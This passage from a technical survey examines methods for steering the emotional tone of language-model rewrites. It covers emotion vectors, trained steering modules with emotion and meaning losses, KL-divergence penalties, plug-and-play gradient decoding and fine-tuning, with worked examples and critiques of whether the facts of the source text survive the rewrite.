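| C | (4, 3, −1) | (0, 3, −1) | (0, 0, −1) |
| D | (4, −3, −1) | (0, −3, −1) | (0, 0, −1) |

The average shift is (4, 0, 0), which is pure anger. Centring the shifts sets the anger coordinate to zero everywhere, and removing the largest component then removes the topic. The final "anger vector" therefore points along sentence length.

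Real shifts are less uniform, since some answers will be angrier than others. If the anger coordinate varied between 2 and 6, centring would leave values of −2 and 2. Anger would then be the largest source of variation once the topic was removed, and the method would find the right line. But if anger varied more than the topic did, the second operation would delete the anger. Under the printed formulas, the method therefore works only if the emotion varies across scenarios, but less than the topic does.

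The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary. The shifts vary equally along (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), so the calculation can return either one, and adding the wrong one would make the text calmer. The usual remedy is to choose the vector that points the same way as the average shift, so that $v \cdot \bar\Delta$ is positive.

The paper's appendix doesn't resolve either point, but the results suggest that the actual computation differs from the printed formulas. At the lowest steering strength, all 24 vectors (eight emotions in each of three models) raised the target emotion's score. If the signs were random, the chance of getting all 24 right would be about 1 in 17 million. Yong and colleagues also plot the cleaned shifts and describe compact, well-separated clusters, one per emotion. Under the printed formulas, each emotion's shifts average to about zero, even after components are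 deleted, so the clusters should overlap.

One possible explanation is that the code skips the centring, or adds the average back before the last step. The leading direction would then be close to the average shift, and EmoVec would amount to the simple method with some unwanted components removed. Anyone reusing it should follow the released code and check the sign on a few examples.

Sofroniew and colleagues' method of centring and cleaning avoids both problems. They subtract the average over *all* emotions, which removes what emotional stories have in common but keeps what distinguishes anger. They then remove enough principal components of emotionally neutral transcripts to account for half of the variation in those transcripts. Since the transcripts contain little emotion, these components are unlikely to be emotional. The cleaning made their measurements less noisy from token to token,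 but their main findings held without it, so a plain difference between averages may be good enough.

### What a final-layer vector does to the odds of each word

EmoVec adds its vector at the last layer only, where the effect on the next word is easy to calculate. The model holds a list of weights $u_w$ for each word $w$ in its vocabulary (strictly, for each token). Leaving out a rescaling step for now, the word's score is

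$$z_w = u_w \cdot h$$

After steering, the score is

$$z'_w = u_w \cdot (h + \alpha v) = z_w + \alpha\,(u_w \cdot v)$$

The added term, $b_w = \alpha\,(u_w \cdot v)$, does not depend on $h$, so a given word receives the same bonus or penalty at every position in the text.

Steering therefore multiplies the odds of word $w$ against word $k$ by $e^{b_w - b_k}$. If $w$ has a bonus of 2 and no other word has one, its odds against the rest grow by a factor of 7.4, as in the earlier example with "unacceptable". This raises a probability of 1% to 6.9%, 20% to 65%, and 90% to 98.5%.

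The effect accumulates over a text. If an angry word has a 1% chance of appearing at each of 100 positions, the text will contain an average of one such word without the bonus and about seven with it.

Most current open models, including the Llama and Qwen models that Yong and colleagues steered, rescale the hidden state before scoring, which makes the bonus only nearly constant. They divide it by its overall size, $r$, so the steered score is

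$$z'_w = \frac{u_w \cdot h + \alpha\,(u_w \cdot v)}{r(h + \alpha v)}$$

with any fixed rescaling weights absorbed into $u_w$. If the vector makes the hidden state larger, the division shrinks all the original scores. Suppose the hidden state has length 100, and the vector, at a strength of 50, is perpendicular to it. The new length is $\sqrt{100^2 + 50^2}$, about 112, so every original score falls to 89% of its value. A correct date with odds of 1,000 to 1 against a wrong one then has odds of only about 480 to 1, although the vector favours neither.

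The bonuses can be listed before the model writes anything. Sofroniew and colleagues did this for several of their emotion vectors by multiplying each one by the word weights. Some of the words with the largest bonuses and penalties were:

| Vector | Larger score | Smaller score |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | rage, fury | exciting, "postpon" |
| Desperate | urgent, bankrupt | pleased, amusing |
| Happy | excited, exciting | silence, "accus" |
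| Sad | grief, tears, lonely | excitement |

Their vectors come from an earlier layer, so the list doesn't reflect the effect of later layers. It still shows why tone and content are hard to separate in individual words. Calling someone "bankrupt" is a factual claim about their finances. "Accus" begins "accused" and "accusation", which a cheerful rewrite of a news report may need to keep, and "postpon" begins "postponed", which is useful in a complaint about a delay. With a final-layer vector, one could set the bonus to zero for digits, names and other words on the fact list, which would at least protect them from a direct penalty.

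A fixed bonus also can't depend on context, so "furious" gets the same bonus whether it would describe the customer or the company, although only one may fit the source. The vector doesn't set up a new sentence structure in advance, because the model doesn't use the last layer's hidden states when it computes later tokens. The vector affects the rest of the text only through the words already chosen.

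### All layers, middle layers or the last one

Both Diallo et al. and Dong et al. add a vector at every layer. This avoids having to choose a single layer, but the additions accumulate. The difference between angry and neutral texts at layer 10 contains most of the difference at layer 9, so adding both vectors counts much of it twice.

Adding the vector at every layer has a cumulative effect, which helps to explain why small values of $\lambda$ can have strong effects. If the natural difference grows by one unit per layer and later layers pass on whatever they receive, it reaches 32 units after 32 layers. Adding the full vector at each layer contributes 1 + 2 + … + 32 = 528 units, or 16.5 times as much. A strength of 0.15 would then amount to roughly 2.5 times the natural difference, rather than 15% of it. Real layers transform what they receive, so the true factor is unknown.

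Other work targets the middle layers of the model. Sofroniew and colleagues take most of their measurements about two-thirds of the way through, where the hidden states represent, in abstract form, the emotion that will influence the next words. When they changed only the dose in a message about taking a painkiller, the emotion measurements changed too, so these layers respond to a text's meaning and not only to its emotion words. In a separate experiment, they steered the middle layers and changed which activities the model said it preferred. Neither experiment tests rewriting. The blog post *I gave LLMs emotional damage* takes a similar approach, steering layers 8 to 20 of a 7-billion-parameter model.

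Steering at a middle layer lets later layers combine the emotion with the context. Later tokens can also attend to the changed hidden states, so the vector can influence sentence structure as well as vocabulary. Unlike a free response, a rewrite has to keep the facts of a source text. Steering the source tokens would change how the model represents those facts, so it seems safer to add the vector only once the rewrite begins.

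Yong and colleagues chose the last layer because it acts directly on the word scores and because, they report, simple classifiers trained on its hidden states separate emotions best. The evidence for the second reason is weaker than it sounds, since their appendix describes training the classifiers to distinguish social media posts by depressed users from posts by a control group, rather than to recognise the eight emotions they steer. Accuracy also levelled off over the final third of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers, so about nine layers performed similarly. A direct test would steer at each layer in turn and score the rewrites for both emotion and fidelity.

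The best layer probably differs between models, so a layer that works in Llama is only a starting point for another model. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) extracted emotion vectors at every layer of two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In each model, they looked for the direction along which the vectors vary most and compared it with the pleasantness of the emotions. At the best layer, the correlation was 0.76 in one model and 0.83 in the other, close to the 0.81 reported for Claude. However, they also found that these representations emerge in notably different ways in the two models. *Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs* likewise warns that directions built from averages often need careful tuning across prompts and layers.

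### Why the meaning might survive, and what that assumes

The usual argument that steering preserves meaning is that if the two texts in a pair differ only in emotion, their difference contains only emotion, so adding it to a new text should change only the emotion.

This argument holds only if the pairs match in content, which free answers often don't. The same shift must also suit every new text, although anger at a late parcel and anger at a betrayal probably call for different changes. If the vector is added before the last layer, the later layers must also pass it on without disturbing the rest of the hidden state. They aren't built to do this, because each layer's output depends on its whole input.

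Dong and colleagues measured whether their steered text was fluent and whether it stayed on topic, but neither result establishes that the facts survived.

Yong and colleagues offer a geometric version of the argument, suggesting that emotional tone and task content are approximately orthogonal, meaning that their directions in hidden-state space are nearly perpendicular. At the final layer, the vector changes the odds of "3" against "8" in a date according to $\alpha\,(u_3 - u_8)\cdot v$. If $v$ is exactly perpendicular to $u_3 - u_8$, those odds stay the same, apart from the rescaling, but an angry word could still become more likely than the correct date.

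Even a small overlap between the emotion vector and $u_3 - u_8$ can have a large effect if the steering strength is high enough. As an example with invented lengths, suppose $u_3 - u_8$ has length 1 and its cosine similarity with the vector is −0.04, which makes them nearly perpendicular, at an angle of about 92 degrees. At a steering strength of 50, the highest that Yong and colleagues used, the score changes by 50 × −0.04 = −2 before rescaling, which divides the odds of the correct date by 7.4. The facts in the rewrites therefore still need to be checked, even when an emotion vector is nearly perpendicular to some measure of content.

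## Training a steering module with emotion and meaning losses

An emotion vector shifts every hidden state by the same amount. Reichman and colleagues train a small network that computes a different shift for each hidden state. One loss rewards the chosen emotion, and another penalises changes to the hidden state as a whole. Their main tests measure which emotion the model names when prompted about a text, not how it rewrites one.

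The method has four parts:

1. Find the emotional subspace, the few directions in hidden-state space along which texts that differ mainly in emotion vary most.
2. Choose the layers at which to intervene.
3. At each of those layers, project the hidden state onto the subspace, compute a shift there and add it back.
4. Train the network that computes the shift.

### Finding the emotional subspace

The texts come from a synthetic dataset of passages rewritten in eleven emotions, which the same group built for an earlier paper, *Reading with Intent* (2025). All versions of a passage should share its content and differ mainly in emotion.

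As for an emotion vector, Reichman and colleagues start with one averaged vector per text at each layer. They subtract the average of all these vectors from each one, stack the results as the rows of a matrix $X$, and apply singular value decomposition:

$$X = U \Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are the principal components, ordered by how much the texts vary along them. The first $R$ columns form a matrix $B$, which defines the subspace. In the main experiments $R$ is 40, so $B^\top h$ reduces a hidden state from 4,096 numbers to 40.

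Subtracting the overall average does not remove differences in topic. Suppose a sentence about a parcel and one about a football match each have an angry and a joyful version. If the first coordinate is emotion and the second is topic, the four vectors could be (1, 3), (−1, 3), (1, −3) and (−1, −3). Their overall average is (0, 0), so subtracting it changes nothing, and the direction of greatest variation is topic. Subtracting the average of each sentence's two versions would leave (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which differ only in emotion. The paper describes only the overall subtraction, so some of the 40 directions may reflect topic, and shifting a text along them could change its topic.

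The leading directions seem to capture emotion. The first resembles valence, with happiness and excitement at one end and anger and fear at the other. Reichman and colleagues compare the second to dominance, the third to the difference between approaching and avoiding something, and only the fourth to arousal, the scale most relevant to intensity. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the order of the emotions along the first three directions stays similar from layer to layer, with average rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.87.

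The directions also carry over to text written by people. Reichman and colleagues compared each emotion's average position in the synthetic rewrites with its average position in human-written datasets. The cosine similarity averaged 0.83 to 0.94, depending on the model and language. Simple classifiers that used the projected hidden states averaged only 39 to 47% accuracy on the human-written texts. On one collection of English and Spanish tweets, four of the five models tested scored 11%, about the same as guessing at random among nine labels.

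### Choosing layers and computing the shift

To choose layers for an emotion, Reichman and colleagues take texts that express it, add the emotion's average direction to their hidden states, and check whether this makes the texts easier to tell apart from texts with other emotions. They measure this as the probability that a random text with the emotion scores higher than a random text without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They keep the layers, and parts of layers, where the addition improves this probability beyond a fixed threshold, so each emotion has its own set of layers. A layer can pass this test without much influencing what the model writes, because the test measures only how separable the hidden states are.

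At each chosen layer, the module replaces the hidden state $h$ with

$$h' = h + B\,f(B^\top h)$$

Here $f$ is a network with one layer of weights and a GELU function, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. Each target emotion has its own trained module.

For example, suppose the subspace consists of the first two of three coordinates, and the hidden state is (1, 2, 5). The network receives (1, 2). If it returns (−3, 1), adding this to the first two coordinates gives a new hidden state of (−2, 3, 5). The third coordinate stays the same at this layer, though later layers mix all three. A fixed emotion vector would add (−3, 1) to every hidden state, whereas the network can learn to make a smaller change when the text is already angry.

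### The emotion loss

During training, the model is prompted to name the emotion of a text, and the emotion loss depends on the probabilities of the possible answers. The main term of this loss is the negative log-probability of the target word, as in ordinary language modelling. Reichman and colleagues give emotion words a higher weight in this term (apparently 20 in the main experiments) because training could otherwise lower the loss just by suppressing unrelated words.

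They add a margin loss, which compares the target word $e$ with a synonym $s$ and with the word for a rival emotion $j$:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max\big(0,\; m_1 - (\log p_e - \log p_s)\big) + \max\big(0,\; m_2 - (\log p_s - \log p_j)\big)$$

The target has to beat its synonym by $m_1$, set to 0.5, and the synonym has to beat the rival by $m_2$, set to 10. Once the model reaches both margins, the loss is zero.

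Suppose the target is "anger", with a log-probability of −1. The synonym "fury" has −1.2 and the rival "joy" has −6. The gaps are then 0.2 and 4.8, so

$$L_{\text{margin}} = (0.5 - 0.2) + (10 - 4.8) = 0.3 + 5.2 = 5.5$$

Nearly all of the loss comes from the rival, "joy", although its probability is only 0.25%, compared with 37% for "anger" and 30% for "fury". A margin of 10 means that the synonym, "fury", must be $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as the rival. With "fury" at 30%, "joy" would have to fall to about 0.0014%.

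The loss therefore trains the model to assign the label a high probability rather than to make the emotion intense. It also penalizes mixed feelings, because the margin requires the model to give disgust almost no probability even when a text expresses both disgust and anger.

### The meaning loss

The meaning loss compares the final-layer hidden states without and with the shift:

$$L_{\text{sem}} = 1 - \cos(h_{\text{base}}, h_{\text{shifted}}) + \gamma\,\frac{\|h_{\text{base}} - h_{\text{shifted}}\|}{\|h_{\text{base}}\| + \|h_{\text{shifted}}\|}$$

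If two states have lengths 10 and 11 and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the cosine part of the meaning loss is 0.1. The distance between the states is $\sqrt{10^2 + 11^2 - 2 \cdot 10 \cdot 11 \cdot 0.9}$, or about 4.8, and dividing it by the summed lengths, 21, gives 0.23. With $\gamma$ at 1, the meaning loss is about 0.33.

The complete training objective is

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda L_{\text{margin}} + L_{\text{sem}}$$

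where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the weighted term for the target word. With a weight of 20 and $\lambda$ at 1, the example gives 20 + 5.5 + 0.33, so the meaning loss makes up only about 1% of the total. With $\gamma$ at 1, it can't exceed 3 even if the shift completely reverses the hidden state, while the other terms have no upper limit. Training responds to how each term changes and not to its size, so these figures are only a rough guide. They do suggest that the meaning loss has little influence until the model is close to certain of the label.

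The emotion and meaning losses also conflict by design. The model computes its answer from the final-layer hidden state, so that state must change for the answer to change from "joy" to "anger". The meaning loss penalises this intended change in the same way as a change that loses the delivery date.

### Results for nine test sets

Reichman and colleagues tested the modules on Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 and Ministral, which each have roughly 8 billion parameters. The nine test sets are in English and five other languages, and range from tweets and news headlines to German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The researchers counted how often each of nine target labels, including "neutral", was the model's top answer before and after steering.

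| Model | English | Other languages | Hindi stories alone | Meaning loss, English | Weakest target in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% → 83% | 8% → 84% | 7% → 67% | 0.22 | Anger, 58% |
| OLMo 2 | 11% → 91% | 11% → 86% | 11% → 66% | 0.06 | Fear, 75% |
| Ministral | 10% → 91% | 11% → 79% | 11% → 46% | 0.10 | Sadness, 76% |

Each text has only one top answer, so before steering its nine target rates can sum to at most 100% and average at most 11%. The low starting rates therefore don't mean that the models are bad at recognising emotion. The rates after steering are more informative, because a separate module aims at each target and all nine could reach 100%.

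Llama's meaning loss of 0.22 is not negligible. If $\gamma$ is 1 and steering leaves the length of the hidden state unchanged, this loss corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.945, which means the hidden state has moved by about a third of its length.

Control was weakest in Hindi, which Reichman and colleagues attribute partly to the small amount of Hindi in the models' training data. Llama gave the target label to only 33% of the Hindi stories for fear and 20% for surprise. Ministral's happiness module lowered the rate from 14% to 10%. Language coverage doesn't explain every failure, though, since Llama's fear module left the rate unchanged at 8% on English Reddit comments.

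The number of neurons that respond to an emotion doesn't explain the failures either. In Llama's base version, 97% of neurons per layer separated surprise from the other emotions very well, but only 48% did so for fear. Steering still succeeded at similar rates for the two in English, 64% for surprise and 68% for fear.

### Which parts of the method matter

To find out which parts the method needs, Reichman and colleagues changed one part at a time and retrained. They used sadness in French texts for children, anger in English tweets and fear in Hindi stories, which had gone well, moderately and badly, respectively, in the main experiments. The table shows how often Llama gave the target label, in per cent, for some of these changes.

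| Setting | Sadness | Anger | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.4 | 7.0 | 2.4 |
| Main settings | 99.7 | 42.7 | 32.7 |
| Rank 2 instead of 40 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Rank 15 | 30.8 | 17.6 | 22.2 |
| Rank 20 | 93.2 | 99.1 | 81.3 |
| Rival margin 1 instead of 10 | 31.2 | 29.3 | 4.0 |
| Rival margin 20 | 99.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Emotion-word weight 1 instead of 20 | 96.3 | 95.1 | 1.4 |
| Emotion-word weight 25 | 98.0 | 99.8 | 93.2 |
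| No GELU | 25.9 | 11.0 | 1.3 |
| Every layer instead of chosen layers | 66.1 | 64.9 | 12.9 |
| No margin loss | 23.9 | 13.3 | 0.6 |
| No meaning loss | 30.2 | 88.9 | 100 |
| Meaning loss without cosine part | 74.3 | 100 | 76.3 |
| Meaning loss without distance part | 100 | 97.7 | 100 |

As the weight on emotion words rises through eight values from 1 to 30, the anger results are 95, 54, 99, 66, 85, 43, 100 and 92%. A smooth effect of the weight is unlikely to produce this pattern, which suggests that chance differences in training, such as the random starting weights, can move a result by 50 points. The tables give one figure per setting, with no measure of how much repeated runs vary. The main settings also did poorly on anger, so almost any change to them looks like an improvement there.

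Only effects that are large and consistent across all three cases are convincing. Removing GELU or the margin loss cut every rate sharply. The effect of GELU is surprising, because a network without it could still learn to add a fixed vector by setting its weights to zero and keeping its constant term. Fixed vectors do change the emotion of free responses in other studies, so the failure without GELU may come from the training rather than from a basic limit of fixed vectors.

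A wider rival margin also helped, although the rate for anger dipped at the main setting of 10. The best choice of layers is less clear, because steering at every layer lowered the rates for sadness and fear but raised the rate for anger.

The rank results don't show which number of directions is best. Rank 1 failed completely for sadness and fear but reached 100% for anger. Rank 2 outperformed rank 20 in all three cases, but Reichman and colleagues consider its success fragile. In the appendix they adopt rank 20 with margins of 0.75 and 20, while the main text describes rank 40 with margins of 0.5 and 10. The main results for the same three cases are 100, 43 and 33%, which match the main-text settings. Reichman and colleagues therefore probably didn't use the appendix settings for the main results, though those settings might have produced higher label rates.

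When the meaning loss was removed, sadness fell from 99.7% to 30.2%, but anger rose from 42.7% to 88.9% and fear from 32.7% to 100%. The paper's text says that removing this loss causes a collapse, which is true only of sadness. The average across the three emotions rose from 58% to 73%, and dropping only the distance part raised it to 99%.

The meaning loss penalises moving the hidden state, so it should make relabelling harder but keep the state closer to the original. The ablations measure only label rates, so they don't establish whether the meaning loss is worth any drop in those rates. They also don't establish whether the wider rival margin is worthwhile, since it may achieve its perfect rates by moving the hidden state further.

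### From naming an emotion to writing it

The experiments give good evidence that a trained module can control the emotion label a model assigns when prompted. The only evidence on rewriting is the three printed examples, which nobody scored.

A module trained to make the model answer a question with "anger" was not trained to make its writing angrier. When the model rewrites the delivery message, the module might make the tone angrier or only make the word "anger" more likely. To test this, researchers could give the model an ordinary rewriting instruction with and without the module, then apply the same emotion ratings and fact list to both versions.

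The module also lacks a setting for intensity. *Reading with Intent* acknowledges that its data categorize emotions without recording their magnitude, so moving a text from one emotion to another may also change its intensity. One could scale the module's shift, but Reichman and colleagues trained it only at full size, and half the shift may not produce half the anger.

*Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) trains even less, starting from ready-made emotion vectors and learning only one multiplier for each emotion. It also tests whether the model infers the emotion of a text, so its results don't concern rewriting either.

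Yong and colleagues likewise keep the vector's direction fixed, but they train an adapter to set its strength for each scenario. The adapter outputs a multiplier, which the method scales by the length of the current hidden state. They score the model's written responses, so their results are more relevant to rewriting than label rates are.

### Training on whole texts

A steering module can also learn from complete examples of the desired text. Training then minimizes the ordinary language-modelling loss, summed over every token of the example, and adjusts only the module.

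Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, train a network to steer a language model toward the writing style of individual scientists. The network receives three abstracts by an author and predicts a steering vector for each layer of a 4-billion-parameter model. The model receives an outline of another paper by the same author, and training adjusts the network so that the model gives a higher probability to the abstract the author wrote for that paper.

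This set-up needs no separate meaning loss, because the example text already has the right content. An emotional version could train on source texts paired with rewrites that someone has checked against a fact list. The loss would then rise if the steered model gave a low probability to the "3" in "3 March". One token has little effect on the loss in a long text, but extra weight on dates, names and amounts would increase their effect, much as Reichman and colleagues put extra weight on emotion words.

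The measured gain in style was small. A classifier attributed 35.0% of steered abstracts to the right author, compared with 31.0% of unsteered abstracts and 53.2% of abstracts the authors wrote themselves. The gain from steering amounts to about eight of the 203 test abstracts. Popp and colleagues also note that the steered texts may have moved towards human writing in general instead of towards a particular author.

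At least 95% of abstracts stayed on topic with every method tested. But the judge checked only whether an abstract and an introduction belonged to the same paper, so an abstract with a wrong result could pass. Steering lowered quality somewhat. A language model preferred the unsteered abstracts to the authors' own 97.9% of the time, and the steered ones 89.6% of the time. Restricting the learned vectors to three middle layers raised the steered figure to 97.5%, and 34.0% of those abstracts were attributed to the right author.

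Popp and colleagues also computed vectors by hand, subtracting the hidden states for the model's own neutral abstracts from those for the author's abstracts. These vectors did about as well as the learned ones, at 34.5%, but were almost perpendicular to them, with cosine similarities of −0.03 to −0.05. Because two very different shifts can have similar measured effects on style, comparing a learned emotion vector with a known one would be a poor substitute for scoring the text.

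Training made a larger difference when the vectors acted at all 36 layers. The learned vectors still reached 35.0%, but the hand-computed ones fell to 2.5% on a separate validation set. Popp and colleagues say the likely cause is the accumulation across layers described earlier, which training can limit by fitting the size of the shift to each layer.

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, train a much larger module, with 98 million weights for a model of 2 billion parameters. It receives a written description of any concept and computes the shift in three steps, using the updated hidden state each time. The main loss again comes from whole example responses. A further penalty, with a weight of 0.1, is the average cosine similarity between the shifts for different concepts:

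$$L = L_{\text{text}} + 0.1 \cdot \text{average of } \cos(\bar v_i, \bar v_j) \text{ over pairs of different concepts}$$

This penalty discourages the module from using the same shift for everything. Applied to emotions, it would push the shifts for anger and disgust apart, which might reduce the unwanted disgust in angry texts. Unlike the margin loss of Reichman and colleagues, it would not require the model to predict a single label with certainty.

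A language model scored the generated responses from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, instruction following and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which a single low value pulls down sharply. Scores of 2, 2 and 0.5 have an average of 1.5 but a harmonic mean of 1. The module scored 1.015 overall on concepts it had not seen in training. This fell to 0.932 without the penalty, and to 0.837 when the module computed the shift in a single step.

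Jin and colleagues also randomly varied the steering strength during training so the module would work at a range of strengths. The same technique could give an emotion module an intensity setting, though the training examples would need to differ in intensity. Their loss has no term for source facts, and a score from 0 to 2 for instruction following is too coarse to detect one changed date.

### Penalising changes in the model's word choices

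A penalty can also apply to the model's next-word probabilities instead of its hidden states. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when steering leaves the probabilities unchanged and grows as they move apart:

$$\text{KL}(p' \,\|\, p) = \sum_w p'_w \log \frac{p'_w}{p_w}$$

Here $p_w$ and $p'_w$ are the probabilities of word $w$ before and after steering.

In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive a penalty from this measure. They optimise a separate vector for each position in a response, added just before the model computes its word scores. For each prompt, they sample between 256 and 1,024 responses in several rounds, score them with a reward, and adjust the vectors to favour the higher-scoring responses. The reward comes from a model of human preferences for preference tasks and is the share of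 tests passed for programming tasks, but an emotion score could be used instead.

Calculating the divergence over a whole response is difficult because changing one word also changes the context for later ones. Entesari and colleagues therefore approximate it. At a single position, their approximation is half the variance of the changes in word scores, with each word weighted by its original probability. The approximate divergence is small when a vector changes only the scores of very unlikely words, even if the vector is long.

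The approximation works for small changes but can fail badly for large ones. The table applies it to the delivery message from the beginning, where a push raises the score of one angry word.

| Push | Probability of the angry word | Approximate penalty | Actual divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, after "This delay is" | 10% → 45% | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 2, after "due on" | 0.1% → 0.7% | 0.002 | 0.008 |
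| 7, after "due on" | 0.1% → 52% | 0.024 | 2.9 |

In the last row, the angry word replaces the date about half the time. The approximate penalty is still smaller than for the harmless change in the first row, because the angry word was so unlikely to begin with. Entesari and colleagues say their guarantees hold only for small changes. For a rewrite, one could also calculate the exact divergence at dates, names and amounts, where a wrong word does the most damage.

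A test with 100 prompts and a model of about 1 billion parameters compared several penalties. With no penalty, the average reward was 9.31 and the divergence was 162. The paper's own penalty gave an average reward of 9.60 and a divergence of 48. Rewards varied by more than 3 points between prompts, so the gain in reward may be due to chance, but the drop in divergence is much clearer.

The comparison also included a penalty on distance in hidden-state space, which is closely related to the meaning loss of Reichman and colleagues. It reduced the divergence to 0.9, but the reward fell to 8.39, below the 8.89 from picking the best of 256 unsteered responses. At that setting, the penalty prevented nearly all change, including the intended change. A weaker distance penalty might have done better. Penalising the divergence directly did worse than the approximation on both measures, though the reason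 is unclear from the experiment.

A divergence penalty has the same basic weakness as the meaning loss, because it also penalizes the emotional words that the user asked for. The paper's other measures, repetition and the embedding similarity between prompt and response, don't test fidelity either. Entesari and colleagues note that neither establishes factual accuracy.

*Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) uses a similar penalty to select a steering strength for each text, without training a module. Among valid outputs, it searches for the strength with the highest value of

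$$J(\alpha) = \frac{\alpha\,|y_\alpha|}{1 + P}$$

where $|y_\alpha|$ is the length of the output and $P$ is a penalty that grows as the steered probabilities diverge from the original ones. $P$ combines cross-entropy, KL divergence and a term that rewards varied word choices. Measured from the same original probabilities, cross-entropy and KL divergence differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on steering, so including both mostly adds weight to one penalty.

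Multiplying the score by length is a problem for rewriting because an angry rewrite could score higher by adding an accusation that the source never made. With a strength of 2 and a penalty of 1, a 40-token output scores 40 and a 60-token output scores 60.

Adding a fluency penalty would not solve this, since an invented accusation can be fluent. Fluency is also hard to measure. A common measure is perplexity, which is low when a language model gives a text a high probability. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, found perplexity unreliable because repetitive text is easy to predict. A module trained to lower perplexity could therefore learn to repeat itself. They found that the share of distinct words in a text matched fluency ratings more closely.

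*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) adds safeguards during generation, including one that preserves the length of the hidden state, rather than training a penalty. Such a safeguard limits how far steering can push the model from its usual range but doesn't protect any particular fact.

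## Applying auxiliary losses during decoding or fine-tuning

A steering module doesn't change the model's weights and applies what it learned in training to every text. An auxiliary loss can also be used during decoding. As the model chooses each token, a program can compute the loss for the text so far and adjust the hidden states to lower it. Fine-tuning instead uses the loss to update the model's own weights, so the finished model needs no intervention when it generates text.

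### Following a classifier's gradient at every token

The classic decoding method comes from *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019). They didn't rewrite existing texts, but used GPT-2, a model with 345 million weights, to continue short openings such as "The potato" in a positive or negative tone.

The method starts from Bayes' rule. If $x$ is a text and $a$ an attribute such as positive sentiment, then

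$$p(x \mid a) \propto p(a \mid x)\, p(x)$$

The language model supplies $p(x)$, and a classifier with only about 1,000 trainable weights per attribute supplies $p(a \mid x)$. Each new token takes four steps:

1. The model processes the text so far, and the classifier estimates how likely it is to have the target sentiment.
2. The program works backwards through the model to find the gradient $g$, the direction of change that would raise the logarithm of this probability fastest.
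3. It takes a small step in that direction, and repeats the process 3 to 10 times.
4. The model computes new word probabilities from the altered numbers and picks a token.

The numbers that change are the history $H$, the keys and values that the model stores for earlier tokens and consults when it computes later ones. Each step updates a running change to them:

$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha\, \frac{g}{\|g\|^{\gamma}}$$

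Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\gamma$ controls how much the gradient's length affects the update. Unlike an emotion vector, which is the same at every token, this update depends on the text so far.

Without a limit, the steps soon lead to unrealistic text that the classifier nonetheless scores highly. Dathathri and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, on the divergence from the model's original predictions. They also mix the altered probabilities $\tilde p$ with the original ones $p$:

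$$p_{\text{final}} \propto \tilde p^{\,m}\, p^{\,1-m}$$

Values of $m$ between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well. Mixing multiplies every change in the word scores by $m$. In the delivery message, a push of 7 raised the probability of an angry word from 0.1% to 52% at the point where the date belonged. Setting $m$ to 0.8 reduces the push to 5.6 and the angry word's probability to 21%, but at 0.95 the probability is still 44%.

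Both safeguards keep the text close to what the model would have written without steering, but neither compares it with a source, so the content can change along with the tone. From the opening "The chicken", for example, the positive continuation praised a meal and the negative one began "The chickenpox epidemic". In a rewriting task the source would be in the prompt, so the model's original predictions would favour its facts and the KL penalty would indirectly protect them. But the source would also be part of the history that the method alters. Dathathri and colleagues got better results by changing only a recent stretch of the history, which in a rewriting task could start after the source.

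The table gives their results for sentiment. "Best of several" means the classifier chose among several samples after a filter removed repetitive ones.

| Method | Target sentiment, judged by people | Fluency, 1 to 5 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 19.3% | 3.54 | 42.1 |
| Unsteered, best of several | 41.5% | 3.65 | 44.6 |
| Gradient | 39.6% | 2.79 | 41.8 |
| Gradient, best of several | 73.7% | 3.29 | 46.6 |

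The gradient doubled the success rate but lowered fluency by 0.75 points, a drop that did not show up in perplexity. Choosing among unsteered samples worked equally well without reducing fluency, but only works if the model sometimes produces the attribute by chance. For topics such as space or religion, which seldom come up unprompted, choosing among samples raised the success rate only from 11.1% to 15.8%, while the gradient raised it to 46.9%.

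### Why later work moved to prompts, vectors and fine-tuning

One successor to *Plug and Play Language Models*, *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (2020), applied the method to dialogue. But in the overview of emotion control in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample* (Kim and Khalid, 2026), the examples of guidance during decoding date from 2019 and 2020, while those of style vectors and preference training date from 2023 or later.

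The main reason is probably the amount of computation. A 40-token rewrite requires between 120 and 400 rounds of forward and backward computation, whereas an emotion vector requires one addition per token at each layer it acts on. Dathathri and colleagues wanted to avoid the expense of retraining, which has since fallen. In *VA-DPO*, Kim (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model for emotion in 25 to 40 minutes on a single GPU. Current models also follow an instruction to sound angry, which GPT-2 could not do reliably. Entesari and colleagues still use the idea, optimising vectors separately for each prompt.

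### Learning from pairs of rewrites

The most direct way to fine-tune a rewriting model is to train it on source texts paired with finished rewrites. *Reading with Intent* trains an "emotion-translator" this way from Llama 3.1 8B, using 10,000 sentences, each in ten parallel versions. The prompt specifies the source and target emotions, and training uses the ordinary language-modelling loss on the rewrite. In a tenth of the examples, the two emotions are the same and the model must reproduce its input, which teaches it to leave a text alone when nothing needs to change.

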